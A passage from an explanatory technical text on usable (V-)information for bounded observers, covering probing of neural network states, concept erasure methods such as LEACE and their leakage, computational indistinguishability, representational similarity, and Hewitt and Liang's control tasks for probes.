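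Applying a function $g$ to the state creates no new usable information for the observer if V already contains every decoder that first applies $g$ and then a decoder from V. For example, a layer that only rotates or stretches its input creates none for a linear probe, since the probe can absorb the change into $A$. A layer can create usable information only if it computes something the observer cannot. A linear probe cannot reproduce a stack of nonlinear layers, which is why Alain and Bengio's probes could improve with depth.

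### Which of Shannon's rules survive

Like mutual information, V-information is never negative. For the best decoder without the state, V contains a counterpart that ignores the state and does equally well, so access to the state cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. V-information is also zero if the state and the property are independent. In that case, the labels have the same distribution whatever the state, so any distribution that a decoder outputs for one state would have the same expected loss as a fixed guess for all states. Optional ignorance makes every such guess available without the state, so access to the state cannot lower the loss either.

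Unlike mutual information, V-information can differ depending on the direction in which it is measured. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, hard. Xu and colleagues note that if V contains everything computable in polynomial time, the input to such a one-way function can have far more V-information about the output than the output has about the input.

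V-information is asymmetric in the four-state example, even without cryptography. For log-linear decoders, V-information from state to label is 0 bits. A log-linear decoder that predicts the state from the label, coded as 1 or −1, can split its probability evenly between the two states that fit the label. This cuts its loss from 2 bits to 1, so V-information from label to state is 1 bit.

For a limited observer, the total uncertainty about a pair can also depend on which member it predicts first. In Shannon's theory, the entropy of a pair is the entropy of one member plus the conditional entropy of the other, in either order. The state and label in the example have a joint entropy of 2 bits. For the log-linear observer, the uncertainties sum to 2 + 1 = 3 bits if it predicts the state and then the label, but 1 + 1 = 2 bits in the reverse order. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and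 colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of dependence on order and computing power central to a newer measure of how much structure a bounded observer can learn from a dataset.

### Why a larger family can find less

Adding decoders to V can lower the V-entropy and the conditional V-entropy but never raise them, because both are minimized over V. V-information is the difference between the two, so it shrinks if the extra decoders improve prediction without the state more than prediction with it.

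For example, suppose state A always occurs with nouns and state B with verbs, and both are equally common. The small family has three decoders. One reads the state and gives the right tag a probability of 0.9, another always gives "noun" 0.9, and the last always gives "verb" 0.9. This family satisfies optional ignorance. The larger family adds one decoder that always gives each tag 0.5.

| | Small family | Larger family |
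|---|---|---|
| V-entropy (bits) | 1.737 | 1.000 |
| Conditional V-entropy (bits) | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| V-information (bits) | 1.585 | 0.848 |

Without the state, the small family must assign high probability to one tag, and it is wrong half the time. Using the state avoids these errors, and V-information counts the improvement as 1.585 bits, even though the tag has only 1 bit of entropy. Adding the extra decoder removes the need to favor one tag when the state is unavailable, which reduces V-information by almost half.

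Ordinary probes don't have this problem, which affects families that restrict which probabilities a decoder may output. If both families end in a softmax with a free bias $b$, the V-entropy is $H(Z)$ for each, so enlarging V cannot lower V-information.

### Estimating it from a sample

Researchers never have the true distribution, only $N$ labelled states. The natural estimate, $\hat I_V$, applies the definition to the sample, using the decoders that do best on it. Xu and colleagues prove that if the natural logarithms of the decoders' probabilities all lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

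$$\left|I_V - \hat I_V\right| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with both sides in nats. The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how easily V can fit noise. To compute it, give each of the $N$ examples a plus or minus sign at random, and find the decoder whose log-probabilities line up best with the signs. The complexity is the average strength of that match. A very flexible family can match almost any pattern of signs and scores high. The last term allows for an unlucky sample.

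For typical families the complexity shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, as the last term does, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. The bound is not tight. With $B = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term alone is 0.35 bits for 10,000 examples, which is large for a 1-bit label, and 0.035 bits for a million. The limit $B$ also rules out probes with unlimited weights, since these can give a label a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Capping the weights need not lose much information, though. In the product example, capping $w$ at 5 loses 0.01 bits.

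Mutual information has no comparable guarantee. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers any method that takes $N$ samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information that holds with 99% probability for every possible distribution. It proves that, for $N \ge 50$, this bound is at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats with probability at least 96%. A million samples will therefore rarely give a bound above about 47 bits, even if two variables share hundreds. Xu and colleagues find related problems in two popular estimators. One can never return more than the logarithm of its batch size, and the variance of the other grows exponentially with the mutual information.

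This ceiling is too high to matter for most probing, since a tag with 45 possible values has at most 5.5 bits of entropy. It is harder to show that mutual information is low, because an untried decoder might succeed where others failed. V-information avoids this problem because V specifies the permitted decoders in advance, and the bound limits the error in both directions.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) explain in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that, in practice, estimating usable information requires training only two models, one on the inputs and one on an empty input, and comparing their losses on held-out examples. Zhang and colleagues did this with the language model T5 on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The full pairs had 0.969 bits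 of usable information about the answer. The words shared by the two sentences had 0.289 bits alone, so a model could do part of the task without understanding how the sentences relate.

Estimates of this kind can fall slightly below zero even though V-information cannot, so Zhang and colleagues used 0.01 bits as the threshold for a real effect. The estimates can also be too low if training stops before finding the best decoder or if the decoder overfits. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models on SNLI for ten passes through the data, the estimates were lowest at the end, although accuracy had dropped only slightly. The probability that the models assigned to correct answers had started falling long before accuracy did.

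### Scoring single instances

V-information is an average, and Ethayarajh and colleagues break it down into a score for each example. Let $g$ be the best decoder in V without the state and $g'$ the best one with it. The pointwise V-information, or PVI, of a state $r$ with label $z$ is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(r\to z) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](z) + \log_2 g'[r](z)$$

The PVI of an example is the number of bits by which seeing the state reduces the loss on that example. In the text with eight occurrences of "walk", state A occurred with a noun three times out of four. For an observer who can use the true probabilities, a noun in state A has a PVI of $\log_2(0.75/0.5) \approx 0.58$ bits. A verb in the same state has a PVI of $\log_2(0.25/0.5) = -1$ bit, because seeing the state lowers the probability the observer gives to the correct answer. Averaging over all eight occurrences gives the 0.19 bits of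 mutual information again.

A negative PVI therefore does not contradict the rule that V-information is never negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CoLA, a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. "Wash you!", labeled ungrammatical, had the lowest score in the test set, at −4.616 bits. The model given the sentence assigned this label about 1/25 of the probability that the model given no sentence assigned it. Low scores can also reveal labeling errors. "Cynthia chewed." scored −3.510 with the label "ungrammatical", but Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that the label is wrong.

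An example's PVI depends on the distribution that the decoders learned from. "That was great!" could have one PVI if they learned from restaurant reviews and another if they learned from film reviews. For the same reason, the average PVI of a subset is not the subset's V-information. If the subset contains only nouns, a decoder trained on it alone can predict the tag without the state, so the V-information is zero. The average PVI under the original decoders can still be well above zero.

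In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) used PVI to study whether online sellers' texts have changed since AI models began to help people shop. They had GPT-5-mini, standing in for ChatGPT, decide whether to select or pass on each of more than six million Etsy product listings. They balanced the two decisions so that the label had 1 bit of entropy. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the decision with and without the listing's text, separately for listings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

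The older listings had 0.645 bits of usable information about the decision. The newer listings had 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the maximum possible increase of 0.355 bits. Having GPT-5-mini rewrite the older listings added only 0.018 bits, so AI-written prose is unlikely to be the main cause of the increase. In a separate study with human participants, the usable information about people's own choices changed by −0.015 bits (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014). That comparison is looser because participants estimated for themselves how well someone else could predict their choices. The data suggest that the same texts became more informative for one kind of observer and not for another, but they are observational and do not show that ChatGPT caused the change.

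### Choosing the family

No experiment can discover the right V, because V-information can be calculated only after someone has chosen V. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) treat this choice as a hypothesis about the form in which a state encodes a property. They argue that the reasons for the choice have to come from outside the theory. They also extend V-information to measure what a state adds beyond a baseline.

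The choice of observer can even reverse which of two layers has more usable information about the label. Suppose that the layer that computes the product outputs only that product, and that the output is wrong at random for one input in ten. For log-linear decoders, usable information about the label rises from 0 bits before the layer to 0.53 bits after it. For decoders that can also multiply the two numbers, it falls from 1 bit to 0.53. Both results are correct, so comparing the layers requires specifying the observer.

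In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested whether four models that take speech as input encode the speaker's tone of voice in the state from which they produce their answers. They used linear softmax probes because the models' own last step, which turns that state into scores for words, is also linear. Where the emotion signal was strong, the states had 1.49 to 1.75 bits of usable information about which of four emotions the speaker expressed, out of about 2 possible bits.

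They found only 0.23 to 0.41 bits of usable information, out of a possible 1, about whether the speaker was asking a question or making a statement. When they applied the model's own last step to the states, it ranked a random question above a random statement 81% to 83% of the time (a measure known as AUC). The two results are compatible because good rankings don't guarantee good probabilities. The low figure may also be partly due to the small sample of 430 recordings, as the confidence intervals were wide.

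When the aim is to hide information, a poor choice of V can leave it exposed. Xu and colleagues examined methods that train a network's features to conceal a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age, from a decoder that tries to predict it. These methods in effect minimise V-information for that decoder's family. On three standard datasets, the features usually hid the attribute well from the family used in training but leaked more of it to other families. In one case, features trained against decoders that compare a person with similar training examples still let a small neural network predict the attribute with an AUC of 0.857.

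## When a limited observer cannot tell states apart

If a family of decoders cannot detect an attribute, calling states with and without it "indistinguishable" is ambiguous. The word can describe two particular states, a property that varies from state to state, or two whole distributions. An observer may be able to tell every pair of states apart and still be unable to predict the property on which they differ.

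### Telling two states apart

Two states are indistinguishable to V if every decoder in V gives the same output for both. This is an equivalence relation, so it divides the states into cells. Under the possible-worlds rule, we could then say that the observer knows whatever is true in every state of a cell.

For linear decoders, this changes nothing. Take two different states $r$ and $r'$ and use their difference as the weights, $w = r - r'$. The two scores then differ by

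$$w\cdot r - w\cdot r' = \|r-r'\|^2$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. This is always positive, so a threshold halfway between the scores separates the states, and larger weights make the decoder as confident as one likes. In the near-equal layer, "the walk" has the state (1, 1.000001) and "they walk" has (1, 1). The score $10^7(r_2 - 1.0000005)$ is 5 for the noun and −5 for the verb, so the decoder gives each correct tag a probability of 99.3%. Unrestricted linear decoders merge no states at all, and by this definition a linear observer knows everything that an ideal observer knows.

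A weight of ten million is hardly realistic. Suppose instead that the weights can have a length of at most $B$, and that the observer only notices differences in score larger than some tolerance $\tau$. The scores of two states can differ by at most $B\|r-r'\|$, which happens when the weights point along the difference between them. The observer therefore cannot tell the states apart if

$$\|r-r'\| \le \tau/B$$

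With $B = 10$ and $\tau = 0.1$, this merges any two states that are at most 0.01 apart, including "the walk" and "they walk" in the near-equal layer.

When an observer cannot detect differences below some threshold, indistinguishability is no longer transitive. Suppose three states are the numbers 0, 0.008 and 0.016. The observer cannot tell 0 from 0.008, or 0.008 from 0.016, but it can tell 0 from 0.016. The relation therefore does not divide the states into separate cells. Merging all states connected by a chain of such steps would not help, because 125 steps of 0.008 lead from 0 to 1, which would put 0 and 1 in the same cell.

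One could still say that the observer knows whatever is true in every state it cannot tell from the actual one. But then it can know a fact without knowing that it knows it. In state 0, the observer knows that the number is below 0.01, because the only candidates are 0 and 0.008. In state 0.008 it does not know this, because 0.016 is also a candidate. So in state 0 it knows the fact but cannot rule out being in a state where it does not know it. This cannot happen with a partition, because all the states in a cell have the same candidates.

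Rounding does give a partition, but its borders are arbitrary. An observer who rounds to the nearest 0.01 can tell 0.0049 from 0.0051 but not 0.0051 from 0.0149.

### Predicting a property

A decoder that separates one pair of states may be useless for another pair. Predicting a property requires a single decoder that works across all the states, which is much harder. In the example with four states, each pair has a linear decoder that separates it, but the states give linear decoders no usable information about the sign of the product.

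Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, call such a property guarded. Let $h$ be a function that modifies the states, usually to remove a property $Z$ such as a person's gender. It $\varepsilon$-guards the states against V if

$$I_V(h(R)\to Z) < \varepsilon$$

For a property with two values and log-linear decoders, there is a simple test for perfect guardedness, where the usable information is zero: the average state must be the same for both values. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, cite this result for any convex loss, and for cross-entropy the derivation is short. Code $Z$ as 0 or 1, let $p$ be the probability that it is 1, and start from the decoder that ignores the state and always outputs $p$. With natural logarithms, the slope of the average loss as the weights move away from zero is

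$$\mathbb{E}[(p-Z)R] = -p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average states for the two values. If the averages differ, a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and since the loss is convex, a point with zero slope is a minimum. No weights can then improve on ignoring the state.

In the four-state example, the "+" states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the "−" states are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pair has mean (0, 0), so the label is guarded.

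Guardedness depends on how often each state occurs, just as knowledge depends on the set of runs. If (−1, −1) never occurs and the other three states are equally likely, the score $r_1 + r_2 - 1$ is positive for the remaining "+" state and negative for both "−" states. The usable information rises from 0 to 0.92 bits, the label's full entropy, even though the decoders and the three remaining vectors are the same as before.

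### Decoding A and B but not "exactly one of them"

In the same example, let A be the statement that the first number is 1, and B the statement that the second is 1. The label "−" then means that exactly one of A and B is true, which is called exclusive or (XOR). When all four states are equally likely, log-linear decoders perform as follows.

| Property | A score that decodes it | Entropy (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
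|---|---|---|---|
| A | $r_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | $r_2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both A and B | $r_1 + r_2 - 1$ | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Exactly one of A and B | none | 1.00 | 0.00 |

We can say that an observer knows whether a fact holds if decoders in V can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The linear observer then knows whether A holds and whether B holds, but not whether exactly one of them does.

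Possible-worlds knowledge cannot fail like this. If A and B each have a constant truth value throughout a cell, so does every logical combination of them. Philosophers call the general form of this closure logical omniscience. For a limited observer, the argument fails because one decoder answers the question about A, another answers the question about B, and no log-linear decoder compares the two answers. Knowledge defined by V is closed under a logical operation only if, for any two decoders in V, V also contains a decoder that runs both and applies the operation to their answers.

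This failure is less common in real language models than the example suggests. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an Alignment Forum post, discusses the finding that linear probes can decode the XOR of many pairs of features from a model's states, including pairs with no apparent useful connection, such as whether a statement is true and whether the word "banana" is present. One participant in the discussion suggests that the XOR may be a by-product of the model representing one feature slightly differently when the other is also present, for instance because the same attention heads help to write both.

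A tiny difference of this kind is enough. Code A and B as 0 or 1, and let the state have a third entry $c$, which is 0.01 if both are true and 0 otherwise. The score

$$A + B - 200c$$

is then 1 if exactly one of them is true, and 0 if both or neither are. A linear probe can now decode the XOR perfectly, but it needs a weight of 200, and a smaller interaction would require a larger weight. The limit on weights therefore matters again. In the small network studied in *Compressed Computation* (2025), reading out a single feature takes weights of up to 4 on the outputs of the groups of neurons, while reading out an XOR takes weights of up to 13.3. Training methods that penalise large weights will tend to favour the single feature.

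### What a classifier can leak

Researchers often guard a property to keep it out of later decisions. They might remove gender from a language model's states, train a classifier on the modified states to predict people's professions, and hope that its predictions do not depend on gender. If the modified states had no mutual information with gender, the data-processing inequality would guarantee this. V-information does not obey the inequality, so guarding gender against linear decoders might not be enough.

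Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear classifier with two possible outputs cannot leak a guarded two-valued property, provided that V is the family of decoders that compute a linear score but output only one of two probabilities, such as 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. An observer that sees only the classifier's output, a single bit, can copy the bit, flip it or ignore it. Because the classifier gets the bit by thresholding a linear score, the combined procedure is also a thresholded linear score (or a constant, if the observer ignores the bit), and V already contains it. The observer therefore cannot learn anything from the output that it could not have learned from the states directly.

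The restriction on V is essential, as the four-state example shows. Take a classifier that outputs 1 only for the state (1, 1), which it can do by checking whether $r_1 + r_2 - 1$ is positive. When it outputs 1, the label is certainly "+". When it outputs 0, the label is "+" one time in three. An observer who sees only this output gains

$$1 - \tfrac34\times 0.918 \approx 0.31 \text{ bits}$$

about a label on which ordinary log-linear decoders get 0 bits from the states themselves.

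This does not contradict the theorem, because the label is not guarded against the restricted family. If the labels are balanced and the permitted probabilities are $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, with $\delta$ above one half, then a decoder with accuracy $a$ reduces the loss by

$$\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\log_2\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

compared with guessing. A linear decoder gets three of the four states right, so with $\delta = 0.9$ the usable information is 0.79 bits. For balanced labels, then, guarding against the restricted family amounts to making sure that no linear decoder beats a guess by much. Equal averages do not ensure this.

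Ravfogel and colleagues also state the guarantee in terms of accuracy. Suppose the two values of the property are equally common and no linear decoder's accuracy exceeds 50% by $\varepsilon$ or more. Then, for any linear classifier with two outputs, the absolute differences in how often each output occurs between the groups defined by those values add up to at most $4\varepsilon$.

Even that protection can disappear when the classifier has more than two outputs. Suppose a classifier has four classes, one for each quadrant of the plane, with weight vectors $\alpha(1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,-1)$ and $\alpha(1,-1)$. For the state (1, 1), the scores are $2\alpha$, 0, $-2\alpha$ and 0. At $\alpha = 5$, the softmax gives the correct quadrant a probability of 99.99%, and by symmetry the same is true of the other three states. Two of the classes correspond to "+" and the other two to "−",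 so an observer who sees only the predicted class can now recover the label with a linear decoder, and the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1.

Choosing the highest of several scores is not a linear operation, so it can reveal a property that is guarded against linear decoders, even when the scores are linear functions of the state. Earlier work had assumed that a linear layer, such as the one that turns a language model's final state into scores for words, could not recover such a property, but this is true only of the scores themselves. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the construction to any data that lines or hyperplanes can divide into regions, each with a single value of the property. Given enough classes, a softmax classifier can then leak almost the entire bit.

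They tested this on short biographies labelled with gender and profession, using BERT's states. They removed gender with RLACE, which searches for a projection of the states that defeats the best log-linear probe. Afterwards, log-linear probes for gender were less than 2 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the majority gender. Classifiers trained to tell apart pairs of professions, such as physicians and nurses, leaked little about gender. Two-output classifiers trained to leak gender leaked more, though still less than a probe could get from the original states. With four to eight outputs, classifiers trained to leak gender recovered almost all the information about it. This is a worst case, and an ordinary classifier for many professions might leak far less.

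### What linear erasure leaves behind

The best-known method of linear erasure is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. It makes the average states of the two groups equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the states. For a property with two values, it removes a single direction.

He and colleagues applied LEACE to states from four image models, for 85 pairs of attributes of people in photographs. In each pair, one attribute was to be erased and the other stood for a legitimate task. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 (chance level), as the theory requires. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, because averages estimated from one sample differ slightly from those in another. Small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903, so LEACE had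 removed very little of the information available to an observer with even one hidden layer.

The gap depends on what else the observer knows, as well as on how powerful the decoder is. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays in which the legitimate task was to detect a collapsed lung and the property to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

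Suppose a linear score is on average one unit higher for images with a collapsed lung, whether or not there is a tube. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of the rest, so images with a tube would score 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77 units higher on average. LEACE has to remove this difference. For the score to still rise by one unit with a collapsed lung, the tube must lower it by 0.77 units among images with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then look for this shift. Whenever the task and the property are associated, an eraser that preserves a linear signal for the task cannot guard the property both overall and within each diagnosis.

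The experiment bore this out. In the main model tested, the AUC for telling images with a tube from images without one, given the same diagnosis, was 0.870 before LEACE and still 0.771 after it. The AUC of a linear probe for a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and the probe now found treated cases harder to detect than untreated ones. A small neural network's AUC dropped only from 0.918 to 0.897, so LEACE had mostly hidden the diagnosis from linear probes instead of removing it. A variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis lost the overall guarantee, but it restored the linear probe's AUC to 0.865 and left the tube about as easy to detect as LEACE had (0.767). *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also reports that low linear leakage overall does not generally imply low leakage within the classes of a task.

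Even a state that is independent of a property can reveal it to someone with the right background knowledge. He et al. give the example of two independent fair coins and a state that records only whether they match. On its own, the state gives no observer any information about either coin, but someone who has seen one coin can use it to work out the other.

Later layers of the same network can also make an erased property linearly decodable again, since they can create usable information. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) erased the linear signal for how spread out a galaxy's light is, and found that a linear probe could decode it again one layer later.

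Nonlinear erasure aims to make the state independent of the property, which would defeat every decoder. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to turn the original state $R$ into an erased state $E$, and a decoder to rebuild $R$ from $E$ together with the value of $Z$. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between $E$ and $Z$. If the reconstruction is perfect and the independence complete, then

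$$I(R;E) = H(R|Z)$$

so the erased state keeps everything in the original except the property itself.

That result assumes that the rest of the information in the state is independent of the property, which is rarely quite true, and training on a finite sample may not reach the ideal. In practice, the method worked well on BERT's states for the biographies. It lowered the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56%, roughly chance level, while profession prediction stayed at about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, the previous best method reached only 56% to 61% on professions. Simai and colleagues also checked the erasure with nonlinear probes and statistical tests of independence, but tests on a sample cannot prove that no decoder could recover gender.

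### Distributions that no efficient test separates

Cryptographers have a much stronger notion of a limited observer. They ask whether any efficient procedure at all can tell two distributions apart.

Suppose Alice sends Bob either "yes" or "no", encrypted with his public key. With the basic form of RSA, an eavesdropper who cannot factor large numbers can still find out which word she sent by encrypting both and checking which result matches hers. Encryption schemes avoid this by mixing fresh random padding into the message, so that "yes" and "no" each have an enormous number of possible encryptions. Each encrypted text still decrypts to only one word, so an ideal observer can read it.

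Let $P_n$ be the distribution of encryptions of "yes" with keys of length $n$, and $Q_n$ the distribution for "no". A test $D$ is a procedure, possibly a randomised one, that reads an encrypted text and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[D(P_n)=1]-\Pr[D(Q_n)=1]\right|$$

The distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other inverse power of $n$ as the keys get longer. Good encryption schemes meet this standard, assuming certain problems, such as factoring, are as hard as they appear.

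Any two particular encrypted texts are easy to tell apart, just as any two vectors are for linear decoders. A test can contain a copy of one text and check for a match. But no efficient test can recognise encryptions of "yes" in general. If both words are equally likely, the best guess based on a test is right with probability one half plus half the advantage, so this inability is a form of guardedness against the family of all efficient tests.

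That family lacks two weaknesses of the linear one. First, efficient further processing cannot cause a leak, because a test could do the same processing itself. The linear family has no such guarantee, since a log-linear decoder cannot reproduce a four-class softmax. Second, indistinguishability is transitive. If one distribution is indistinguishable from a second, and the second from a third, a test's advantage between the first and the third is at most the sum of two negligible numbers, which is also negligible. With a fixed tolerance of 0.01, the sum could be 0.02, so small differences could again accumulate past the tolerance.

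The definition describes what happens as $n$ grows, but a trained network has a fixed size. Requiring a test to run in polynomial time therefore puts no limit on tests for one fixed network. The network's states have finitely many possible values, so a test could look up the right answer for each value in a table, and its running time would count as constant however large the table was. Likewise, "negligible" describes how an advantage shrinks as $n$ grows, so the term does not apply to a single number such as 0.001.

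For a finite system, cryptographers state explicitly that no test running for at most $t$ steps has an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$. A similar claim about a network would have to specify the observer's computing power, how many labelled states it has, and whether it has the weights. The claim would also need support from a proof or a well-tested assumption, because the failure of a few probes is not evidence of anything like encryption. A cipher relies on a secret key, but an observer with the weights and the states at every position faces no such obstacle, since SIPIT can rebuild the prompt from them.

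### Comparing whole representations

So far the observer has been looking for one property. The same approach can be used to ask whether two layers, or two networks, represent their inputs in the same way. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, measure how well a function from a chosen family V can reconstruct one representation from the other:

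$$S_V(R_1\to R_2) = 1-\frac{\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\,\|R_2-f(R_1)\|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(R_2)}$$

The result is the share of the variation in $R_2$ that $R_1$ can explain. The similarity score is the lower of this share and the share of the variation in $R_1$ that $R_2$ can explain, so a representation does not count as similar to another that contains only part of its information.

For example, let $R_1$ be the four states, and let $R_2$ be the same states with the product of the two numbers as a third entry. A linear map recovers $R_1$ from $R_2$ perfectly by dropping the third entry. A linear map from $R_1$ to $R_2$ recovers the first two entries but can do no better than predict 0 for the product. Each entry has a variance of 1, so this map explains two thirds of the variation, and the similarity is 2/3. The similarity is 1 for an observer who can also multiply.

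Unlike V-information, this score cannot fall when the family grows, because the variance in the denominator stays the same. Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 58 image networks, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. In every comparison, similarity was lowest when V contained only rotations and reflections, higher when it also allowed uniform scaling, and highest when it allowed any linear map plus a constant.

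Researchers usually compare representations with measures whose definitions don't include an observer. Two of the most common, CKA and RSA, test whether inputs that are close together in one representation are also close together in the other. In fully connected networks, the scores for rotation and scaling accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% in RSA, but only 65% in SVCCA, which discards the weaker directions of each representation. A researcher who chooses one of these measures is therefore also choosing an observer, at least approximately.

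Two representations can also be equally useful for a task without being similar overall. Almudévar and Ortega tested this by stitching networks together. They used a simple trained map to feed one network's states into the later layers of another, then compared the accuracy with that of the second network on its own. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. Representations that could reconstruct each other almost perfectly nearly always passed the test in both directions. Many pairs with low similarity also passed, because they shared the information the task required and differed only in the rest. The experiments covered only image networks of the same general type and included no transformers.

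## Control tasks and baselines: separating what the state supplies from what the decoder learns

A probe can tag most words correctly even if the state only identifies the word, because the probe can learn from its labelled examples that "cat" is a noun and "eat" a verb. The grammatical knowledge then comes from the probe's training rather than from the state. These predictions still count in full towards usable information, because it measures how well the best decoder in V can predict the tags, regardless of how much of the tagging the network has already done.

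A probe can predict most words' parts of speech from word identity alone. The first vectors in RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, represent each word without any context. When Hewitt and colleagues trained a linear probe on those vectors, it chose the correct part-of-speech tag out of 17 for 90.8% of words. A deeper layer's score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline before it can count as evidence that the layer encodes grammar.

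### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang compare a probe's score with the score the same kind of probe gets on a task with no grammar to find. For their tagging control task, they give each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often than rare ones. Every occurrence of a word gets the same tag, so "walk" might be tagged as an adverb in both "the walk" and "they walk".

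The control task has the same inputs and the same possible outputs as the real one. To do well on it, a probe has to work out from the state which word it is looking at and recall the label that word had in training. It can only guess at words it has never seen, so the best possible score is a little below 100%. (The Rademacher complexity in the error bound for V-information also tests decoders on random labels, but it draws a new one for every example. Drawing one per word leaves a pattern that carries over to new sentences.)

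Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Tagging (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point on tagging and by more than 21 points on the control task. Even the linear probe memorises a lot, and the extra capacity mostly lets it memorise more. The tiny gain in tagging may therefore owe more to the probe than to ELMo.

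Choosing a probe is harder for dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The number of possible answers varies with sentence length, so the control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules, which makes the correct answer the word itself, the first word or the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the states of two words together through a matrix of weights, was more selective (6.6) but found only 89.0% of the edges. Hewitt and Liang accept that researchers may sometimes prefer the more flexible probe here, because a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntax.

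They also tried to make the flexible probes more selective. For tagging, cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the one-layer probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Penalising large weights also helped, as did training on fewer sentences, although the smaller training sets substantially reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular precaution at the time, but at a typical setting it slightly lowered the tagging selectivity of both hidden-layer probes. Stopping the training early made little difference to tagging.

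Researchers usually restrict a probe to prevent overfitting, where it does well on its training data but badly on new data. But a probe that has memorised one label per word also does well on new sentences that use the same words, so it is not very surprising that dropout, a precaution against overfitting, fails to prevent this memorisation.

### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs a baseline, but object to using the control task. Real words can be ambiguous, as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives a word the same label, so it doesn't look much like language. Its ideal solution is a lookup table with no trained weights, which returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for a new word. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at using lookup tables. Pimentel and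 colleagues see no reason to penalise probes for memorising, since children have to learn words one at a time and memorising is a large part of knowing a language.

The two sides also disagree about one kind of tagging mistake. In the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", the Penn Treebank tags "Systems" as a singular proper noun. The hidden-layer probe often tagged such words as plural proper nouns, while the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe detected two separate features, a plural ending and a proper name, and combined them into a tag that the network had not formed itself. Pimentel and colleagues argue for using a better probe, since more accurate probes make fewer mistakes overall.

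If the aim is to estimate mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues are right, and it doesn't matter whether the network or the probe combined the features. But it matters a great deal if the aim is to find out what form the information takes in the network, because a probe that combines two features performs a processing step that the network may never perform.

### Networks with random weights

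Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with a baseline that passes ELMo's trained word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. The linear probe gave these results.

| States | Tagging (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

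Layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher than layer 2 on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to layer 1 being closer to the word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use it as a clue to the tag.

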